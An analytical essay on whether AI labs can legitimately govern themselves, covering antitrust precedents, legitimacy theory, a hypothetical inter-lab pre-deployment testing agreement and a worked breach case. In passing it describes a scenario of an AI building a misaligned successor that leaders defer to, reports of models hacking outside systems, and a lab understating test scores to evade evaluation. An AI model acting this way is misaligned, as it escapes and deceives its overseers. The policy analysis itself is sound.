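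The best precedent for labs is an agreement between washing-machine makers. In the late 1990s nearly all the manufacturers selling in Europe agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The European Commission found in 2000 that the agreement restricted competition, but exempted it. Buyers would save on electricity, and the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers could still compete on price and quality.

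The Commission was much less forgiving in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Labs could reply that the carmakers held back a technology that protected people, whereas a pause would hold back one that might harm them.

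Labs would still have to prove their case. The Commission could measure how much electricity a washing machine used, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a six-month pause would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The labs would also need to explain why each could not add safeguards to its own models instead. Their best answer is probably that a lab slowing down alone would lose customers to less careful rivals. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept a similar argument for environmental agreements. A short pause after a failed test would be easier to justify than a general limit on progress.

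An agreement that included Chinese labs would have to satisfy China's Anti-Monopoly Law as well. That law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, but it allows exemptions for some agreements that serve the public interest.

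## Who gave these bodies the right to make rules?

Most of these bodies gave themselves the right to make rules. A union's members join by choice and elect its leaders, so the union has a good claim to make rules for them. It has no such claim over foreign producers, and a global union federation has only a partial one over workers in supplier factories. Frontier labs have the weakest claim, because they write their own safety commitments, judge whether they have kept them, and expose people to risks that those people never accepted.

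### Participation, results and acceptance

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) gives two reasons why people might have a duty to obey a rule they dislike. The first, which Scharpf calls input legitimacy, is that the rule expresses their own preferences, through votes or direct consent. The second, output legitimacy, is that the rule serves their common interest, usually by solving a problem they could not solve separately.

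Scharpf's standard for output legitimacy requires both good results and safeguards, such as courts and elections, that stop rulers from using their power for their own benefit. A lab that has so far avoided a catastrophe has met only part of this standard.

Consent is the best foundation for input legitimacy, since people can hardly complain that something they agreed to wronged them. But a body that needs everyone's consent may never decide anything. Majority voting avoids this deadlock, though Scharpf thinks votes alone give the losing side a reason to accept the result only if the members share an identity and the majority cares about the minority's welfare. Actors in one union might trust each other that much, but Americans and Chinese voting together on AI probably would not.

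Scharpf mainly worries that a decision can be legitimate in one country and do damage in another. In the 1990s, for example, the German central bank's interest rate decisions could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for them.

In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore asked how a private body gains authority without a state behind it. The paper deals mainly with forestry, where schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council certify timber from well-managed forests. It distinguishes three kinds of acceptance, borrowed from the sociology of organisations. Acceptance is pragmatic when a forest owner gets a certificate because a big retailer prefers certified wood, moral when an environmental group backs the scheme because it thinks the scheme is right, and cognitive when people in the trade take certification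 for granted. Pragmatic acceptance is usually the easiest to win and to lose, since the owner has no reason to stay certified once the retailer stops asking for certified wood.

### Why obedience is not enough

People may obey a body because they fear it, because it pays them, or because they think it is entitled to decide. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein 2011) defines political legitimacy as "the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community". The factory owners in Bangladesh who fitted fire doors did so because foreign clothing brands required it and they wanted to keep their orders. This does not show whether the owners thought the brands had the right to inspect their buildings, or whether the brands did have that right.

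Steven Bernstein adds that a body has real authority only if its members let its decisions replace their own judgement, rather than choosing each time whether to go along. By this test, the joint promises AI companies have made so far hardly create an authority, since each company still decides for itself what its promise requires.

He also observes that private schemes for social and environmental standards face much stricter demands to be democratic than agreements between governments do. A treaty can rest on the consent of the states that sign it, but a private scheme has to explain why anyone should follow its rules. A club of AI companies should expect the same question, though it would have less to explain if it claimed less authority. Labs that agree to test their own models are mostly making a rule for themselves, whereas labs that decide how fast AI should develop, or which rivals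 may buy chips, are making rules for other people.

### The people each body leaves out

Members of SAG-AFTRA elect its president and national board, and they vote on its main contracts. Participation can be low, and only about one in six eligible members voted for the 2026 agreement with the studios. But the others could have voted, and members who dislike the rules can resign or choose financial core status.

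A Romanian producer has no vote on Global Rule One, and neither does a Romanian camera operator who loses work when a film goes elsewhere. Both have some protection, because the union claims authority only over its own members and the producer can hire other actors. Outsiders have occasionally influenced the rule. After British producers protested in 2002, the guild limited it to actors living mainly in the United States. Scharpf notes that unions and professional associations depend on voluntary compliance or act "in the shadow of the state", whose courts they need when people refuse to comply. SAG-AFTRA needed a Californian judge to collect from UFO Pictures, which gave a public body with its own mandate a chance to check what the union was doing.

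Workers are less evenly represented in global framework agreements. Most of the companies that signed them are from continental Europe and negotiated with unions they already knew at home. A global federation answers to its member national unions, so a machinist in a Cambodian factory can influence an agreement if she belongs to an affiliated union that head office listens to. But most workers in supplier factories have no union at all. The German unions that sided with Daimler over how to recognise the UAW did represent workers, but not the Americans whose rights were at issue.

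Results can make up for some of this. The Bangladesh Accord protected people whose lives were at risk, and Bangladeshi unions signed it along with the global federations. The factory owners, who were responsible for the repairs, had no seat until the local council took over in 2020. The danger may have justified leaving them out, but their exclusion may also help explain why one of them went to court.

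Frontier labs hold no elections, and nobody independent judges their results. Paying customers have at least agreed to a lab's terms, even if few read them. But a patient whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to anything, and she has no subscription to cancel or job to resign from. Her position is like that of Scharpf's French worker, except that the German central bank at least answered to German law. A lab does her no wrong by being careful, but it is a problem that the lab decides on her behalf how much risk is acceptable while earning money from the activity that creates the risk.

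### One set of marks for the labs

Tony Rost's 2026 paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared the labs' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the American regulation of medical devices and the EU AI Act. It rated each arrangement on six questions drawn from political theory, using a four-point scale of strong, adequate, strained or failing. The labs' commitments, which included the 2023 White House promises, the Seoul promises and the companies' own frameworks, got the worst ratings.

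| Dimension | Question | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Labs define the risks and choose the tests, without democratic authorisation |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what labs do, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing | Labs report on themselves |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Labs can correct their own models, but nobody can make them |
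| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest a decision? | Failing | Labs revise their commitments alone |
| Subsidiarity | Does the right level of authority decide? | Strained | Each lab's policy applies everywhere, whatever local governments prefer |
| Institutional resilience | Does anything take over if one part fails? | Failing | No outside body steps in if a lab's own safety governance breaks down |

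Of the other five arrangements, only Britain's AI Security Institute failed on anything; it cannot stop a release it thinks unsafe. American medical device regulation did best, mainly because the regulator can order recalls. Rost thinks publishing more information would not by itself repair the labs' commitments, because no outsider has the standing to act on it.

Rost made these ratings himself on a scale he designed, and he says other analysts should test them. He also acknowledges that the labs may score badly because their commitments are voluntary, not because their models are hard to oversee. The accountability rating now looks slightly harsh. Rost gives California's SB 53 credit for making labs report incidents, but the law also lets the state seek penalties when a large developer departs from its published framework. Since he wrote, METR's staff have also moved into Anthropic's offices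 with the right to publish their conclusions. The ratings for legitimacy and non-domination would probably stay the same, since neither change gave the public any say in what the labs promise.

### Who should set the pace?

Critics on the left and the right accuse Amodei of designing rules that suit his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf says each of the proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they get in its way.

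Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one of those jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

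METR takes no money from AI companies, which addresses one of Karpf's worries, but its staff may still be tempted to change employers. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was fairer in September than in November, when Amodei asked for a law letting the government block training runs. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI goes further than Karpf. In *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), he told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry", comparing it to a sport, which needs a referee who is not also a player.

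David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI czar, makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei wants too much government. He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Fortune (2026) explains the charge as Anthropic using fear of AI to get Washington to make rules. Such rules could plausibly favor Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while a startup would struggle.

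In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would eventually cover much smaller ones. He has a point about the threshold, because a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips could pass it in about three days, and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

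When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", and told the labs to stop pretending that they needed permission (exchange collected in Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He has also defended the White House Accord as better than waiting for an international agreement. That comparison is fair, because an agreement with China could take years, but Congress could also pass a law without waiting for China.

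Sacks's argument also counts against the accord. If labs cannot be trusted to influence a regulator's rules, it is odd to trust them to write the rules without a regulator. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Sacks could answer that a voluntary accord at least doesn't harm startups, which is true as long as nobody makes signing it a condition of doing business. He also has an interest in the outcome. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles.

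### Private rules while legislators wait

The best argument for letting labs make rules is that nobody else is making them. On the day the companies signed the White House Accord, Speaker Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The next Congress wants to do more, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, describe private rules spreading in similar conditions, where governments had failed to deal with environmental and social problems.

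Johnson's position also weakens the objection that private restraint overrules the voters, since he has told the companies that safety is their responsibility. But his remark on television did not give them any authority, and he speaks for nobody outside the United States.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a standard that fits temporary rules well. As Steven Bernstein summarises it, an institution should not be blatantly unjust and should provide benefits that people would not get without it. A modest set of safety rules meets this standard easily if the alternative is no rules, but it may fail if the alternative is a law that the private rules have delayed.

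Suppose a private rule prevents 20 units of harm a year and a law would prevent 60. If the law would otherwise arrive in three years, the private rule prevents 60 units in the meantime, but each year it delays the law allows 40 more units of harm. The private rule therefore does more good than harm only if the delay is shorter than 18 months. If the law were ten years away, the break-even delay would be five years. If the law were three years away but the private rule prevented only 5 units a year, it would be about three months. This calculation assumes that the harm prevented each year stays constant, so if AI is becoming more dangerous, delay does more harm than the calculation shows.

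Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a weak accord deserves suspicion when it appears just as legislators are getting interested. Private rules are easiest to defend when they are strong and legislation is a long way off.

There are examples of both effects. The labs' safety frameworks helped shape SB 53, so they may have brought that law forward. Responsible Care, by contrast, shielded the chemical industry's reputation without cutting its members' pollution. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares Washington's approach to that of programmers who keep patching bad code until they can make no progress. The paper mainly criticises the use of old laws for new technology, but a voluntary accord can be the same kind of shortcut if companies and officials come to rely on it.

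A company that publicly asks for legislation is at least not openly trying to prevent it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A lab risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so a better test of its sincerity is how it lobbies once a bill has a real chance of passing.

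### Remedies that other bodies have tried

A private body can give outsiders seats, as the Forest Stewardship Council does. Its economic, social and environmental members each hold a third of the votes, and each group splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. This stops timber companies from outvoting everyone else, but it has not spread the benefits equally. *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council* reports that the scheme has certified more forest in developed countries than in developing ones. A 2018 study by Allen Blackman and colleagues found no significant effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico. The seats improved participation, but a forest owner in a poor country still has to pay for an audit and find a buyer who cares about certification.

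Appeals and published reasons have a more encouraging record. The best example is the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. The board publishes its reasons, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts. In January 2021 the board overturned four of the first five decisions it reviewed. That May it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no end date. Facebook then set the suspension at two years and published the penalties it would use in similar cases.

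The board has much less influence over the rules themselves. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful conduct, and the board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily. A similar panel for AI could decide whether a lab had followed its own framework, which OpenAI currently decides for itself. To protect people who are not customers, the panel would have to hear their complaints too, and the lab would have to get the panel's consent before weakening the framework.

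An expiry date can stop a temporary rule from becoming permanent by default only if somebody acts when the date arrives. In 1990 a British government committee under the lawyer David Calcutt proposed giving newspapers 18 months to show that they could regulate themselves. In 1993 Calcutt reported that the new Press Complaints Commission had failed and recommended a tribunal with legal powers, but the government did not create one. The commission survived until 2014, three years after the public learned that journalists had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone. Parliament could have kept the commission from surviving by default if it had passed a tribunal law in 1990 that would take effect automatically unless members voted to keep self-regulation.

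## What would an enforceable agreement between labs contain, and whom would it miss?

An enforceable agreement would need a duty that outsiders can check, a judge the labs do not choose, and a deposit that each lab pays before it has any reason to cheat. Labs could write such an agreement now, but it would not cover the Chinese companies whose models trail the leading ones by a few months, and enforcement might be too slow against a signatory determined to cheat.

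### An illustrative agreement

The following design is only an illustration, and no lab or government has proposed it. Its one requirement is that a lab let an outside evaluator test any much more capable model for 30 days before deploying it widely among its own staff and AI agents. The lab must wait for the results and let the evaluator publish a summary, but it then decides for itself whether to go ahead, even if the model fails the tests.

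The duty applies to internal use because a lab gains a lot from using its best model internally, above all for AI research. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a check before public release would come too late. It cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI that has automated research builds a misaligned successor, and leaders in the company and the government soon defer to it. The post adds that delaying public releases widens the gap between what labs have and what everyone else understands. A scenario is not evidence, but an unreleased model was behind most of the activity in the real Hugging Face attack.

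Letting the lab make the final decision avoids arguments about whether a model is safe enough. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, though he would still give governments the power to block a model. But a lab could get alarming results and deploy the model anyway.

The agreement covers each signatory, the companies it controls, and anyone it gives a copy of the model to. SAG-AFTRA's contract has a similar rule for digital replicas. The agreement takes effect when four of the five leading labs have signed, so no lab is bound alone. But two labs could then block it by refusing to sign. Before Rana Plaza collapsed, a proposed safety agreement in Bangladesh stalled this way when only two brands had signed.

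The duty applies when a model scores at least ten points higher on an agreed index than the last model outsiders tested, and the lab wants either to give it to more than 50 people or to use it to develop future models. Since the comparison is with the last *tested* model, a lab can't avoid the duty by improving in small steps, and three gains of four points would pass the ten-point threshold.

The nearest precedent is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted by Häggström). Anthropic decides which models qualify. An index is more objective but still imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic had a range of about 1.3 to 3. A measure based on training computation would be easier to evade. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to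 evade it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing power when it runs.

A small secretariat funded by all the signatories assigns the evaluator. The lab being evaluated can reject one candidate but cannot choose its own evaluator. This borrows from the Bangladesh Accord's independent chief inspector. Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. In June, Amodei asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had money and access to models. Until that happens, METR would probably do many of the evaluations, despite its small staff and its social ties to the labs.

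The evaluator publishes a summary within 30 days of finishing and marks anything the lab has removed. Anthropic (2026) has asked governments to make developers disclose results, risks and incidents, so it could hardly object to the principle. Rival labs learn only whether the test happened on time. INPO's members tell one another much more, but labs that shared their test dates would reveal their release plans. The public would have to take some of the conclusions on trust, as it does with INPO's grades.

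Each lab pays a deposit on signing and loses it if it breaks the rule. This replaces the diamond dealers' reputation bond with cash. The deposit would have to be very large. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If using an untested model early raised that valuation by 1%, OpenAI would gain $14 billion. If the chance of detection were 50% and there were no other penalties, it would take a deposit of $28 billion to deter OpenAI, which is nearly all the money it was trying to raise.

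No lab is likely to deposit that much, and American and English courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. A smaller deposit would still help deter cheating if a lab also expected cheating to drive away customers or staff, or to end its rivals' restraint. Any forfeited money should go to safety research, because rivals who stood to receive it might make false accusations.

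A lab that disputes a breach can appeal to binding arbitration, as the clothing brands could. The two cases in The Hague took around two years, and a frontier model is out of date long before that, so this agreement gives the arbitrators 60 days. An emergency arbitrator can also give an interim order in about 15 days, though courts in some countries may not enforce it. The International Chamber of Commerce already offers this service.

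A lab must give a year's notice to leave, and the duty and the deposit continue until the year is up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Notice gives the remaining members time to respond, but they also learn from it that a competitor intends to race, and they may race too.

The agreement expires after three years (the first Bangladesh Accord ran for five) unless the signatories renew it at least a year before the end. The early deadline reduces the temptation to cheat near a known end, but only if the labs renew. The agreement lapses sooner in any country whose law requires the same tests.

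### What could make a lab comply?

None of the joint promises to the White House or in Seoul makes formal use of the five sources of leverage below.

| Leverage | Who controls it | Does it work across borders? | Use for AI safety so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Whoever holds the money, under the contract | Yes, once the lab has paid | No joint commitment requires one |
| Chips and cloud computing | Chip designers, cloud companies and the US government | Partly, since Chinese labs can get some chips at home | Export controls, which do not depend on a lab's safety promises |
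| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Yes, if the lab needs cover | Some insurance for AI agents depends on an audit |
| Purchasing | Governments and large companies | Only if the lab wants those customers | No joint commitment relies on it |
| Recruitment | Researchers and engineers | Partly, because of visas and politics | Informal pressure between labs |

Computing power is potentially the strongest means of enforcement. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal for cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off those who break the rules. These steps are easier for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for models in use, which receive huge numbers of small automated requests. A cloud contract could bar a lab that breaches the testing agreement from getting new capacity until it complies.

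But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be punishing either a company it partly owns or that company's competitor. If the suppliers agreed to act together, an excluded lab could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A lab with its own data centres would keep the chips it already had, so suppliers could only slow its expansion.

Insurance would matter more if a cloud company or a large customer required it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, sells insurance for AI agents, conditional on an audit against its own standard. That could be a starting point, but the risk that an agent gives a customer the wrong refund is much easier to insure than the risk that an unreleased model helps build a dangerous successor.

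Purchasing power is easier to use. A bank could, without anyone else's consent, require its AI suppliers to have signed the agreement. A government could do the same for a whole country's public services. But governments don't always want more caution, as the 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff about military pressure suggests.

Recruitment already has some effect on labs' practices, if Amodei is right that rivals copy the practices that attract people to Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice the company is known for, leading rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

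A lab may also overestimate what caution would cost it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period and a delay to its next model, according to Parekh. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the delays were short.

### How far behind are the labs outside?

Most of the strongest non-signatories would probably be Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far these models trail the leaders depend on the test:

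- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores at the frontier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.
- A Mozilla report from September put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In hacking, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared it with closed models.

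All three compare released models. The gap that matters for this agreement is between the models companies can use internally, and it is probably wider because the leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released.

There are also many companies to persuade. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies but dozens of strong Chinese ones. The Chinese companies take turns in the lead, so an agreement with this year's best Chinese lab might not cover next year's. Some companies outside the agreement may also be American. Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, and its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

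Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no safety framework from any of them in late 2025. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, set up safety teams and be more open about risks.

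Under the Chinese commitments, companies did not have to say when they would halt development or deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions among the features of the labs' frameworks. But Chinese developers have published some safety work. DeepSeek reported safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, the same year. The testing agreement requires much less than a halt, so some of these companies could sign it without going far beyond what they have already promised at home.

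### Chips as leverage, and as a reason for distrust

The United States has more power over Chinese labs than any private agreement would. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips.

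Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

A threat changes a company's conduct only if the company can avoid the punishment by behaving differently. The chip controls apply to a Chinese lab whether or not it tests its models, so they give it no reason to test them. The United States could offer licences to labs that admitted outside evaluators, but that would mean letting better chips go to the companies it is trying to hold back, and few people in Congress would support it.

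The controls also make American safety proposals look less sincere. Amodei supports both talks with China and three bills to tighten chip controls. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to keep a lead long enough to use it carefully. A manager at Moonshot could just as reasonably conclude that an American competitor wanted to inspect Moonshot's models and take away its chips. The leverage from the controls also won't last indefinitely. In December 2026, TechNode reported DeepSeek's claim that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models ("DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips").

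### When a rule slows only its members

A carbon tax in one country can push steel production into another, which economists call leakage. An agreement between AI labs could have a similar effect. If it makes signatories slower or more expensive, customers may switch to a non-signatory's models, and researchers and investors may follow.

Customers can already switch to open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of these, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March.

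The testing agreement would cause less leakage than a pause on releases, because customers would not lose any product already on sale. The larger risk is that outsiders catch up. Suppose the nearest outsider is 93 days behind and each test delays the signatories by 30 days. If the outsider isn't delayed too, the lead disappears after about three generations of models. But followers copy the leaders' published methods and distil their models, so delaying the leaders also delays them. If each 30-day test slowed the outsider by 15 days, the lead would last about six generations. In both cases the lead would probably last longer than these estimates, since a lab can keep working with its older models during a test.

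The value of a rule that binds only the leading labs depends on the danger. If the worst risk comes from the most capable model, for instance one that helps build a successor nobody understands, testing a handful of labs covers most of that risk. Testing could also reveal a dangerous ability months before an open-weight model has it, which would give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

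If any moderately capable model can do the damage, the rule only delays it by the months until a comparable open-weight model is released. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can wait for that release. Anyone who downloads the weights can then remove the safeguards by further training and run the model on their own machines, where no cloud company can cut them off.

### One breach, from detection to penalty

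Suppose Lab B, a signatory, finishes training a model on 1 March. Its engineers give the model little time to reason when they test it, and it scores eight points above the last model outsiders tested, two short of the ten-point trigger. With more time, it would score 13 points above that model. On 5 March the lab gives the new model to 2,000 engineers and starts using it to develop its successor.

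On 20 March an engineer who has seen the higher score tells the evaluator about it. The case could easily have ended before then, because nobody outside the lab knew there was anything to look for. Managers might have ignored an internal complaint. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

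The evaluator asks for the logs. Lab B says they contain trade secrets, but under the agreement refusing would itself be a breach, so after a week it hands over a redacted copy. The evaluator then spends two weeks testing the model, giving it more time to reason, and gets 13. On 12 April the secretariat declares a breach.

Lab B appeals, arguing that the agreement never specified how much reasoning time a model could use during the measurement. This is a good argument if the drafters left that out. They could set the conditions in advance, but a new way to get better results from the same model would soon create another gap.

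On 27 April an emergency arbitrator orders Lab B to stop using the model widely until outsiders have tested it for 30 days. If the lab obeys, it serves the waiting period late and loses much of the time it gained. But 2,000 engineers have relied on an untested model for 53 days, and nobody can remove what it contributed to its successor. The final ruling comes on 11 June, and the bank pays Lab B's deposit into the research fund.

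The process stalls if Lab B ignores the order. The deposit is the only money the secretariat already holds, and a lab that expects to gain $14 billion may willingly give up $1 billion. Other signatories could go to court, but a judge would struggle to supervise which model a company's engineers were using. Cloud companies could refuse to give Lab B new capacity, though each would decide alone for fear of an antitrust suit. Large customers could leave. But any of them might wait to see what the others did.

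If Moonshot did the same thing without having signed the agreement, the case would not get as far as 20 March. Its engineers would have no evaluator to call, and the other labs would probably learn about the model when Moonshot released it.
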